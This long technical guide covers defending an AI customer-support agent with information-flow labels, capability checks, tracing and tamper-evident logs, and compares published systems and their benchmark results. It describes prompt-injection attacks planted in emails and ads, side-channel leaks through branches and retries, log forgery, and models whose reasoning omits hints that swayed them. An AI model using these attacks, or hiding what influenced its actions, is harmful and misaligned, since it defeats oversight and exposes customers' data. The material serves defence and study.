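In a third case, planted text in the email leads the assistant to look up Tom's order as well. The context window gains the tag "private: Tom", and so does the reply. The software blocks the reply even if it is addressed to Maya, and doesn't need to ask anyone, because no ordinary ticket requires sending Tom's data to her. The software only compares tags, so it would also block a reply that never mentions Tom. The assistant has to start again with a clean context window to answer Maya.

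Refunds are harder because every ticket begins with an email. The context window is therefore untrusted from the start, and the rule for flow 10 would block every refund. Tracking each field separately helps because the order number and the amount can come straight from the order database, but the decision to pay still depends on what the customer wrote.

The retailer therefore needs an explicit exception. Ordinary code removes the "untrusted" tag from the refund request when the courier's records show the parcel as lost and the amount is no more than the customer paid. Engineers call this endorsement when it raises trust, and declassification when it relaxes secrecy. Systems do very little useful work without such exceptions, so much of their safety depends on how well the exceptions are written.

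### Where the designs put the check

CaMeL (2025), which builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans. As Girrens and Wang describe it, a privileged model turns the user's request into a program, and a quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text and returns values such as a date or an amount. Planted text can corrupt these values but cannot add a step to the program. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and who may receive it.

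FIDES, a Microsoft system from the same year, keeps the usual loop in which the model reads each result before choosing its next step. It maintains one running label for the model's context and checks every tool call against that label and the labels of the call's arguments. It can also hide a result from the model until the model needs it, which delays making the label more restrictive.

SPA plans first, like CaMeL, but checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It also carries labels from one request to the next by storing each result with its label and a short description. A later planner sees only the description, but if its plan retrieves the result, the original label comes with it. In the support assistant, memory notes would keep the tags of the emails they came from.

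*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FLOWSEAL, a system that intercepts tool calls without changing how the agent plans. It allows messages to recipients the data's owner trusts and never allows messages to blacklisted ones. For all other recipients, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the private records the agent has read and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. After a block, the agent can ask the owner for permission.

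*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also acts just before a tool runs. Software turns the authenticated request into capabilities, which are narrow permissions with limits on resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. Nothing the model writes can create or widen a capability. A second check traces whether untrusted or protected data has a path to the call.

Data Flow Control moves enforcement into the database. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2026), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, distinguish it from access control, which governs who may read a table. A flow rule also depends on which rows contribute to a result. In the policy language of Summers and Wu's *Data Flow Control* (2026), the retailer could write this rule for refunds:

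```
SOURCE REQUIRED Orders SINK Refunds
CONSTRAINT Refunds.order_id = Orders.id
  AND Refunds.amount <= Orders.amount_paid
ON FAIL KILL
```

Every new refund must then derive from a real order and cannot exceed the price paid, or the database cancels the query. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends this to agents by treating each tool call as a row the agent wants to insert into a table. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to rebuy a shirt. The agent opens the mailbox for a checkout code and finds an advertisement with an instruction to buy diet pills as well. The purchase looks normal, but the rule blocks it because the product number came from an email, not the user's order history.

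The designs also make different assumptions about who the attacker is, and SPA, PACE and FLOWSEAL would all need changes to fit the retailer's support assistant. SPA and PACE treat the person making the request as trusted and the content the agent encounters as untrusted. A customer's email is the request but may also be an attack, so the retailer would have to treat its own standing instructions as the trusted request and every email as data. FLOWSEAL assumes a dishonest requester but leaves prompt injection out of scope.

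### What the tests found

Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, or AgentDyn, a harder extension. Attack success is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Arrows in the table point from the comparison condition to the full system, and ranges cover three models.

| System | Test | Attack success | Tasks completed | Other costs |
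|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, rerun by Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, worst attack type | 48–100% → 0.3–36% | 63–76% → 35–60% | Rules for each tool |
| FIDES, rerun by Li and colleagues | WASP (web tasks), worst attack type | 5–19% → 24–40% | 79–87% → 0–60% | Labels for each tool |
| PACE | AgentDojo, worst attack type | 48–100% → 0–8% | 63–76% → 60–75% | A description of each tool's effects |
| SPA, labels off → on | AgentDojo, 949 attacked runs | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% | 53% of runs end at the label check |
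| FLOWSEAL, against a detailed privacy prompt | 105 scenarios, shared-document attack | 52% → 0.5% of private items leaked | 45% → 72% | $0.017 and 37% more time per run than no defence |
| Data Flow Control for agents | AgentDyn, one model | 0% | 61%, up 6.5 points | Rules for each task |

The two reruns come from a competitor. The FIDES row looks odd because attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. The system may have performed badly because it wasn't built for this test. Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their comparison partly because they could not integrate it with their benchmark.

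The finding that CaMeL completes fewer tasks is easier to believe. On AgentDyn, where the agent often has to read something before it knows the next step, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 0% to 4% of tasks. Summers and colleagues tested a different model on the same benchmark and also classed CaMeL as a defence that stops attacks but completes few tasks. A plan written in advance suits routine work much better than work that depends on what the agent finds.

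SPA's figures separate the effect of planning first from the effect of labels. With labels switched off, only four of the 949 attacks succeeded. Switching them on stopped those four but cut completed tasks by 24 percentage points. That seems a large loss for stopping four attacks, but the attack mostly planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. Labels matter more when an attacker supplies a false value, such as a bank account number, for a step already in the plan, and this attack hardly tested that. If the label check cut the retailer's completed tickets by the same 24 percentage points, about 530 a day would go to the support team.

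PACE had the best results of any system tested on several benchmarks, with the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and a tie for lowest in 14 more. When the researchers ran an automated search for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases, 21 succeeded against the undefended agent and none against PACE. The paper's proofs cover a strict version of PACE, but the experiments used a looser one that can restore a call after the path check has blocked it. The results are good evidence for the looser version, but the strict version's guarantee doesn't apply to it.

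FLOWSEAL presents attacks that contain no planted commands. In one, the attacker shares a document with a blank section for the agent to fill in. In another, the attacker asks the agent to delete the false entries from a list, so the remaining entries reveal what is true. FLOWSEAL cut leaks in the second attack from 76% to 2.3%. On live Gmail and Notion accounts, the leak rate for this attack was 35% with a model-based privacy checker and zero with FLOWSEAL. At 1,000 tickets a day, the extra $0.017 per run would cost the retailer about $17 a day.

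Much of that protection still comes from a model's judgment. When FLOWSEAL's content checker was replaced with one that always approved, 25% of private items leaked in the shared-document attack. With one that always refused, the agent completed no tasks. FLOWSEAL also made the agent too cautious. When the owner was willing to consent, the agent shared only 33% of the requested items, compared with 61% to 86% under the other defences, mainly because it asked for consent less often.

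Summers and Wu enforced data-flow rules inside the database and measured close to zero average overhead on five database engines, while existing methods that record the origin of every row can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. In a test of 1,000 status updates, 30% of them illegal, the database rule and GPT-5.2 both classified every update correctly, but the rule was about 100 times faster. This version checks one query at a time, so it cannot follow data that passes through the model between two queries.

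### Labels that spread until everything is blocked

Tags accumulate as an agent works, and only an exception can remove them. After enough steps, most of the data the agent handles is tagged as both secret and untrusted, so the rules block nearly everything, a problem engineers call label creep.

In PACE's component tests on a set of AgentDojo cases, the undefended agent completed 77% of tasks and 37% of attacks succeeded. The path check alone, which stops calls that untrusted data could have influenced, cut successful attacks to zero but also cut task completion to 14%. The capability check alone also cut successful attacks to zero, and the agent still completed 65% of tasks. For the retailer, this suggests first checking whether a refund is within the customer's entitlement, and checking what influenced the refund call only where the first check leaves a gap.

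Tracking more precisely what influenced each call also reduces needless blocks. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that seem to have flowed into a call. On AgentDojo, it removed half of the label creep with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes, and almost all the calls that carried out attacks kept their labels. Because the method estimates the flows, some certainty is lost.

Dividing the work among several agents is another option. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in networks of agents, without running any language models. Fewer tool calls picked up a sensitive label when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when one agent held the sensitive tools. But adding agents also adds links to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, five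 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. No layout prevented label creep altogether, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

The retailer could give the payment key to a second agent that receives only an order number and looks up everything else itself. The customer's wording would then never reach the agent that pays.

### Flows outside the tracked part

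The guarantee covers only the flows that the software tracks. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found two leaks in CaMeL that show how easily the software can miss a flow.

The first leak uses a branch that doesn't run. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable. An attacker can have a public variable start as "true" and become "false" only if the customer's bank balance is low. When the balance is high, nothing changes the variable, so it keeps its public label. Its value reveals that the balance is high, and the program can email it out.

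The second leak is in the ordinary code around the tracked program. CaMeL runs its program inside a loop that retries after a failure. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit of it. An attacker who can trigger enough attempts can recover the whole secret.

SPA's plan language appears to exclude both. A variable in a plan receives a value only once, and SPA ends the request when the check fails instead of letting the planner try again. But Data Flow Control relies on retries to complete so many tasks. Summers and colleagues tried three responses to a blocked call, and attack success stayed near zero with all three. Ending the run lowered task completion by 36 points, and a vague warning lowered it by 10.5 points. A message that explained the broken rule and pointed to acceptable sources raised it by 6.5 points. A team that handles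 valuable secrets should limit the number of retries and keep secret values out of the messages. For most support work, the explanation is probably worth the small leak.

### Exceptions and missing policies

FIDES has an optional exception for values with few possibilities, such as a yes or no, because they can carry little information or influence. Garby and colleagues accept that this is defensible, but point out that someone examining a particular run cannot tell an intended exception from a real leak. A hundred yes-or-no answers can together reveal an account number, even though each may be harmless alone.

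Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value carries a label and a program can raise a value's trust level only through a visible command, "endorse". Their computer-checked proofs show that no program in the language can leak data untracked, except through what it reveals by failing to finish, and that endorsing data does not weaken the protection of secrets. Attacks on an agent they built in LLMbda succeeded in two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks switched off. Switching those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. A team that uses another system can apply the same principle by putting every exception in one file, with an owner and a reason, and logging each use.

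All these systems also need somebody to write the rules. A cautious default gives no private data to a tool that nobody has described and treats the tool's results as untrusted. PACE refuses calls to such tools, whereas *APPA* can accommodate them, which lets a team add labels gradually.

A model can draft the rules. Summers and colleagues corrected the rules for ten tasks by hand, used some of them as examples, and had Claude Opus 4.8 write the rest. Some were too strict. With Kimi K2.5, which was already almost perfect on the AgentDojo tasks, the rules stopped every attack but also blocked some safe actions. The attacks in AgentDyn put the planted instruction in the same document as information the agent needed, so the rules couldn't separate the two by the origin of the data. The researchers used a language model to look for instructions in the text, so the 0% attack success depends partly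 on how well that model detects them. Rules for known tasks are also easier to get right than rules for requests that customers haven't written yet.

### When to remove a tool instead

If no legitimate task needs a path, deleting it is better than labelling it. A deleted path needs no policy, has no label creep and leaves no exceptions to audit. The retailer can switch off image loading, so it doesn't need a rule about which private data may travel in an image link.

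Narrowing what a tool can do often removes the need for a check. An email tool that accepts any address needs a check on where the address came from, but one that can only reply to the address on the customer's account doesn't, because it has no address field for an attacker to fill. Limiting lookups to the customer who wrote the email is even more effective because it keeps "private: Tom" out of Maya's ticket, which prevents the third case in the worked example.

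Restricting tools also has limits. In Li and colleagues' tests on MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, a simple list of allowed tools reduced attack success from 33–87% to 0.7–16%, but refusals with the GPT model doubled from 28% to 56%. On another benchmark, MSB, 31–59% of attacks still succeeded against a filter that removed tools a task didn't seem to need. The filter has to keep the tools the task requires, and an attacker can use those too.

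Labels are worth the effort for paths that legitimate tasks and attacks both use. In the support assistant, once the retailer has restricted the email tool and the lookups, the main shared path left is the refund.

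## Recording how each output was produced

Even with restricted tools and labelled data, the retailer's assistant will pay some incorrect refunds. If a customer disputes one, or the finance department finds forty that look alike, somebody has to work out why the assistant paid. Much of the information they need exists while the assistant is running. The labels show where each value came from, and the rule check produces a decision. Both disappear when the run ends unless the software saves them in a trace.

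### Setting up the records

Each agent first needs its own name and credentials, which no other program uses. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, adds a named owner, a record of who approved the agent and a list of the credentials it holds. If the agents shared an account or used an employee's login, the retailer couldn't tell whether the support assistant or the marketing department's agent had changed a memory note. The identity should also include a version, because the support assistant may have different instructions and a different model in November than it had in March.

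The next item to record is the trace identifier, a random string that the surrounding software creates when a run begins and attaches to every model call, tool call and hand-over to a person or another agent. Programs usually pass it to each other in W3C Trace Context, a standard header that also carries the identifier of the step that made the request. Without this header, an agent and an outside tool server start separate traces with nothing to connect them, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains.

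Memory can also break the connection, because a later run that loads an old note has a different identifier. If the software saves the original run's identifier inside the note, an investigator can trace the note back to the email it came from.

The software then writes a record at each step, including failed steps and calls that a rule blocked. Blocked calls matter because, as Goli warns, an agent may then look for another route. The model shouldn't write these records itself, since it may leave things out or describe a step that never happened.

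Finally, each output needs a link back to its trace. The retailer can store the trace identifier beside every sent message and in the reference field of every refund. A complaint about either then leads to the right run with one search. (Marks that travel with published content serve readers outside the organisation and are a separate technique.)

### What each record contains

Not every step fills every field, but a consequential action such as a refund should have all of them.

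| Field | What to record | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of the step, from synchronised clocks | Nobody can put events from different systems in order |
| Agent | Name, version and credential | Several programs could have acted |
| User | Whose request started the run, and how the system verified them | An impersonator looks like the customer |
| Model and prompt version | Model requested, model that answered, versions of the system prompt and tool descriptions | A change in behaviour has no visible cause |
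| Retrieved items | Identifier, hash and labels of each item | Nobody knows which version the model read |
| Tool arguments and results | Full values, and the origin of the sensitive ones | The trace shows a refund but not its amount |
| Authorisation decision | Allowed or refused, policy version, values the rule compared | An investigator has to guess which rule applied |
| Human approval | Who decided, when, and what they saw | Nobody can judge whether the approval meant anything |
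| Effect | The change that the outside system confirmed | A request looks like a completed payment |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. If the returns policy has changed since a disputed refund, its hash will no longer match the one in the trace. A hash can't restore the old text, so the retailer also has to keep earlier versions of its policies.

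The record should include tool descriptions because they are part of the model's input. Goli wants a policy layer outside the model to make and record each authorisation decision. The record should also include the permissions in force at the time, because a written policy of minimal access doesn't prove that the agent had minimal access when it acted.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

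Teams don't have to invent a format for all this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Spans with the same trace identifier form a tree. The project's conventions for generative AI fix the names of the operations and fields, so that tools from different vendors can read the same trace. A much shortened run of the support assistant would look like this:

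```
invoke_agent support-assistant
├── chat                         (model asks for the order)
├── execute_tool look_up_order
├── chat                         (model asks for a refund)
├── execute_tool issue_refund
└── chat                         (model writes the reply)
```

When a tool runs on an outside server that uses the Model Context Protocol, the server's span appears beneath the agent's call if both sides pass on the trace context. The conventions also record the model an application requested separately from the model that responded. A request for a general model name may go to a dated version, and the difference can matter when behaviour changes suddenly.

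The defaults suit engineers who monitor speed and cost better than they suit investigators. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the developer opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. A team that switches on standard recording might therefore get a trace showing that the assistant called the refund tool at 10:02, but not the amount or order number. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference to it on the span. The content can then have stricter access rules than the timing data.

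In the text from before a move in 2026, the fields for model calls and tool calls don't cover authorisation decisions, policy versions or human approvals, so the retailer would have to add fields for these itself. Automatic recording doesn't cover every tool, so developers may also need to write spans for tools that run inside their own code.

The conventions are still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, where they had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's notice at the old address, *Moved*, confirms the move. An earlier version had already renamed the field for the model's provider. These changes are not a good reason to delay using the conventions, but a team should store the version of the conventions with each trace. Otherwise a search for last year's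 refunds may miss every record that uses the old names.

### The trace of one refund

Suppose Maya's parcel never arrived and the assistant refunded her. The run has the identifier 7f3a. Its opening record names the agent (support-assistant, version 14), its owner (the head of support), the model that answered, the version of the system prompt and the customer, whose sender address matched her account. The main records that follow are these:

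| Time | Step | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Fetch email | Email 901, with hash; "untrusted", "private: Maya" |
| 10:02:12 | Load memory note | Note 77, with hash; written in run 52c9; "untrusted", "private: Maya" |
| 10:02:14 | Look up order | Order 8821, £64 paid |
| 10:02:15 | Query courier | Parcel status: lost |
| 10:02:16 | Search policies | Lost-parcel rule, version 6, with hash |
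| 10:02:19 | Request refund | Order 8821, £64; both values from the order database |
| 10:02:19 | Check authorisation | Allowed under refund policy 9: status is "lost", £64 is no more than £64; no human approval required |
| 10:02:20 | Issue refund | Payment service confirms refund 5521, £64 to the original card |
| 10:02:24 | Send reply | Message 3310 to the address on Maya's account |
| 10:02:25 | Update memory note | Note 77, new version with hash |

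An investigator can now answer four questions without interviewing anyone.

- Who acted? Version 14 of the support assistant, with its own payment key, after an email from Maya's address. The head of support is responsible for it.
- What did it read? One email, one memory note, one order, the courier's status and version 6 of the lost-parcel rule.
- Why did the system allow the refund? Refund policy 9 permits one when the courier reports the parcel lost and the amount doesn't exceed the price paid. Ordinary code compared the recorded values.
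- What changed? £64 went back to Maya's card, she received a reply, and the assistant rewrote her memory note.

The trace shows that the courier's system reported the parcel lost, but not whether it was lost. It also doesn't show whether the memory note influenced the refund. The assistant loaded the note before it asked for the refund, but it loaded several other things as well.

### Use and derivation in the PROV model

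That gap between reading something and acting because of it is familiar from work on provenance. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from the organisation that sets web standards, describes the history of any object with three kinds of thing. Entities are objects such as emails, orders or refunds. Activities are events that use or produce entities. Agents are the people, organisations or programs that bear responsibility. In simplified notation, part of the refund looks like this:

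```
used(issue_refund, order_8821)
wasGeneratedBy(refund_5521, issue_refund)
wasDerivedFrom(refund_5521, order_8821)
wasAssociatedWith(issue_refund, support_assistant)
actedOnBehalfOf(support_assistant, head_of_support)
```

The last line records delegation. In PROV, whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome. It is sensible to apply this rule to the owner of an AI agent.

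PROV also treats use and derivation as separate facts. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The artist used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. The refund amount certainly derives from the order, because code copied it from there. Derivation is harder to establish for the reply, which the model wrote with an email, a note, an order, a delivery status and a policy in its context window. The trace proves that the model had all five, but it can't show which of them shaped the text.

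The retailer probably doesn't need to store every run as a PROV graph. It can keep OpenTelemetry traces and work out the PROV relations for the few runs that somebody investigates.

### What happened, what influenced it and what supports it

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing agents and concludes that people often confuse three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

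| Question | How to answer it | Maya's refund |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Read the log | The assistant loaded the note and then requested £64 |
| What influenced the action? | Change or remove an input and run the step again, or track the flow of information | Would it have requested the refund without the note? |
| What supports the action or claim? | Compare the content of the evidence with the claim | Does the courier's "lost" status justify a refund under the policy? |

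An input can influence an output without supporting it, or the reverse. Suppose the memory note reads "parcels often go missing, refund without questions". If the assistant would have queried the delivery without the note, the note influenced the refund. But it doesn't support the refund, because it came from Maya's own emails and is no evidence about this parcel. The courier's status supports the refund even if it didn't influence the output.

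The survey also sorts recorded links by origin. Software produces instrumented links as it runs, such as "this step received this document". People or models add inferred links later, after a judgment or an experiment. The agent supplies declared links, such as a citation, and these are the weakest. Most trace viewers draw all links as similar lines, so it is worth storing the origin of each one.

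Even a log of every token only shows what happened. Wang and colleagues recommend logging at the level of steps and spending the money on the ability to rerun those steps and on a fixed procedure for judging support. For the retailer, two people could read a sample of replies each month and mark whether the policy text supports each statement. They would need to agree beforehand on what counts as support and report how often they disagree.

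Moving decisions out of the model and into code also makes it easier to establish what influenced them. The code that allowed Maya's refund compared a delivery status and two amounts, so nobody has to experiment to find out what affected the result. Uncertainty about influence is limited to the model's decision to ask for a refund.

### Why a citation doesn't prove influence

Many assistants cite sources, but they may not have used those sources to produce their statements. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes correct citations, where the source supports the claim, from faithful ones, where the model actually used the source to produce the claim. If a model recalls a fact from training and then attaches a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but unfaithful.

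Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested the faithfulness of a model's citations. They gave the model a question and five passages and recorded which passage it cited. Then they copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked again. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers pasted four words from that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

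Between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the doctored passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 3% on a set based on ordinary web pages. Three models that were trained further with rewards for correct answers did about as badly, in an experiment large enough to detect a change of roughly seven percentage points.

All four models were small by current standards (7 billion parameters), so these rates may not apply to the model the retailer rents. The pasted words also repeat part of the answer, and a model could have read them where they were pasted, so some of the citations that moved may be more faithful than they look. A citation that did not move could still be unfaithful. I think the result is good evidence that superficial word matches can determine a citation, but weak evidence of how often this happens.

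Tests of whether citations support the claims they accompany give very uneven results. In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports from the web and used a model as judge to compare each claim with the page it cited. Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the models could make 150 tool calls instead of 2. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real biomedical papers and found that 37% fully supported the claim, 47% supported part of it and 16% pointed to the wrong paper.

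*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, which put citation accuracy at 78% to 94%. The rate clearly depends on the models, the questions and the strictness of the judge. The judges also make mistakes. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models at deciding whether a source supports a claim. They scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly accepted cases and has a maximum of 1. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but an automatic citation check can still only find suspicious replies and can't certify the rest.

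*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found claims in chat assistants' answers that matched pages the assistants had retrieved but never cited. The list of retrieved items in the trace is therefore a better starting point for an investigation than the citations in the reply.

### Why the model's own explanation doesn't prove it either

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an investigator will want to read it. Wang and colleagues class this reasoning as declared evidence because it is text the model produced, not an observation of the computation behind the answer.

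Researchers test such explanations by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion that the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 models with publicly released weights, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 40% to 90% of the cases where it had changed their answer. Young cites earlier tests that found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When the hint was a user's suggested answer, the average in Young's study was 54%. This is a concern for support desks, where customers constantly suggest the answer they want.

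A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they recognised, but a simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a team that stores only the final answer loses most of the acknowledgements.

The exact percentages are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 13 points apart. But even the best model left out the hint in about a tenth of cases. The reasoning is worth recording when the provider supplies it, because a mention of the memory note would give the investigator something to test. If the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the note may still have affected the output.

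### Replaying a run

To test whether the note influenced Maya's refund, the retailer can run the same step again without it. A single rerun proves little, because a model usually picks each token partly at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to make the random choices repeatable, but OpenTelemetry describes the same seed as making the same result only "more likely". A customer who rents a model has less control than Khan and Bhuyan, who could treat repeated runs as identical because they ran the models themselves and always took the most probable token.

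By the time someone replays the run, the provider may have replaced the model, the courier may have found the parcel, and the returns policy may have changed. A live replay could also pay Maya a second time. The replay should therefore use the recorded tool results and have no working credentials.

A reasonable procedure is to repeat the step, say, 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the assistant requests a refund in 18 runs with the note and 4 without it, the note almost certainly affects that decision. If the counts are 18 and 17, any effect is probably small, but 20 runs of each are too few to rule one out. The comparison shows how this model tends to behave with these inputs, but it does not quite prove what caused one past output.

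Replaying a whole run is harder because the model may call a tool that it didn't call the first time, and the trace then has no recorded result to return. It is usually enough to replay only the step that produced the refund request, using the same context window. This requires a record of the window's full content, or of references from which the software can rebuild it.

### How much to record, and where

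Full recording takes little storage. At 8 KB per call, 12,000 tool calls a day produce 96 MB, or about 35 GB a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Context windows take more space because each one repeats the earlier results. If a ticket needs 12 tool calls, with one model call before each and one at the end, its results would appear 78 times in total across the windows. Saving every window in full would take about 624 MB a day, or 228 GB a year. If the software saves each item once and lists the items in each window, the total stays much closer to 35 GB.

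Storage is therefore a poor reason for the retailer to record only a sample of runs. Sampling works well for measuring average speed or cost, but an investigation needs the records of particular runs. If the retailer records a random 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that it will have no record of any of five fraudulent refunds. Keeping every run that includes a refund is better, but the software can apply that rule only after the run, because nobody knows at the start whether the assistant will issue one. A high-volume system can hold the full record briefly and then discard the details of harmless runs. People's time is scarcer than disk space, so it makes more sense to record everything and have people check a sample of the replies.

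The team also has to decide where to record. Software inside the agent has access to the prompt version, the memory notes and the exact contents of the context window, but a bug can leave out a step, and an attacker who takes over that software can falsify its records. A gateway, a separate program that relays requests to tools and models, can record those requests whether or not the agent's own software does. It is also a natural place to decide whether to authorise them. However, it misses anything that happens inside the agent's software and any request that reaches a tool by another route.

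For the refund, the retailer should use both and add the payment service's confirmation as a third record of the same event. It can then compare the three records automatically using their shared trace identifier. A payment without a matching gateway record means that something issued the payment through an unmonitored route. Protecting the records from later changes is a separate task.

How much to record can depend on the risk. Goli points out that an agent that summarises public documents doesn't need the same evidence as one that moves money or changes records. Wang and colleagues suggest checking claims against sources afterwards for low-risk question answering, tracking the origin of each argument for agents that use tools, and tracking the history of memory items for agents that keep them. The support assistant does all three kinds of work. For a question about opening hours, the retailer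 could keep the step records and drop the text. For a refund, it needs every field in the table, the origin of the order number and amount, and enough of the context window to rerun the decision. The main benefit of lighter records is that the retailer holds less of its customers' private correspondence.

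## Keeping the records complete, tamper-evident and lawful

The software that issued Maya's refund also wrote most of the refund's trace. The trace can look complete even after a bug or a later edit, so anyone in a dispute with the retailer would have little reason to trust it.

Careful reading doesn't reliably detect tampering. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one change to each of 115 records of coding agents' runs and asked models and people whether someone had altered them. The best model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

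Records also lose content without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Few agent systems guard against either problem. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues graded traces as merely logged, tamper-evident (later changes leave signs) or attested, and found few reports of the two stronger grades. They relied on published descriptions, so some systems may have undocumented protections.

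### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents' tool calls from a separate machine, uses this formula:

hash(i) = H(hash(i − 1) ‖ i ‖ content(i))

H is a hash function, ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, and i is the entry's sequence number. Here are three entries from Maya's refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

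| No. | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order 8821, £64 paid | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | Refund of £64 allowed under policy 9 | a3f1 | 7c20 |
| 3 | Refund 5521 issued, £64 | 7c20 | e95b |

If someone changes the amount in entry 2, its content no longer hashes to 7c20. They can replace 7c20 with the new hash, but entry 3 still holds the old one. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the entry numbers and a hash in entry 3 that doesn't match the entry now before it.

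The end of the chain is weaker. Nothing follows entry 3, so a forger can change it and recalculate its hash. A forger can also cut entries off the end, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. Someone who controls the whole log can change entry 1 and recalculate every hash from there on. To expose these changes, the retailer has to regularly send the latest hash and the number of entries to a place the forger cannot reach.

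Mixing a secret key into each hash makes the hashes harder for an attacker to recalculate. In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a keyed chain exposed all 500 attempts to tamper with ten-entry logs. But the test left out two of the most serious cases, an attacker who has the key and one who cuts off the end of a log. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces one defence against stolen keys to Schneier and Kelsey's work of 1999. The software regularly replaces the key and destroys the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge entries made with earlier keys.

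### Merkle trees, signatures and time-stamps

To check an entry in a chain, an auditor must recalculate every later hash up to one they trust. A Merkle tree shortens this work. The software hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. The auditor then needs only one extra hash per level to confirm that an entry belongs to the log. For the retailer's 12,000 daily tool calls, that is 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs 3 KB of proof for a log of 80 million events. The auditor can also check Maya's refund without seeing any other customer's records.

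The root is also convenient to send outside the company because it is tiny and reveals nothing about the contents. The retailer can sign the root and have an independent time-stamping service certify when the service received it.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) added tamper-detection layers one at a time and tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the last entry. Adding a Merkle tree exposed them all. Neither layer exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two consistent histories and shows a different one to each party. Detecting a fork required a comparison with a root published outside the operator's control.

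These protections require little computing time or storage. The full recorder took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or about 0.6 seconds of computing and 6 MB of storage a day for the retailer. In *AuditWeave* (2026), hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding entries to a plain list, but one processor core still handled about 44,600 events a second.

Bindschaedler and colleagues published a root on a blockchain after every 100 events. On a low-cost network, they project a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events, or about $100 a year for the retailer. On the main Ethereum network, the same schedule would cost the retailer about $300,000 a year. The retailer's assistant takes 12 minutes on average to make 100 calls, and an intruder could rewrite the records of those calls before the software publishes their root.

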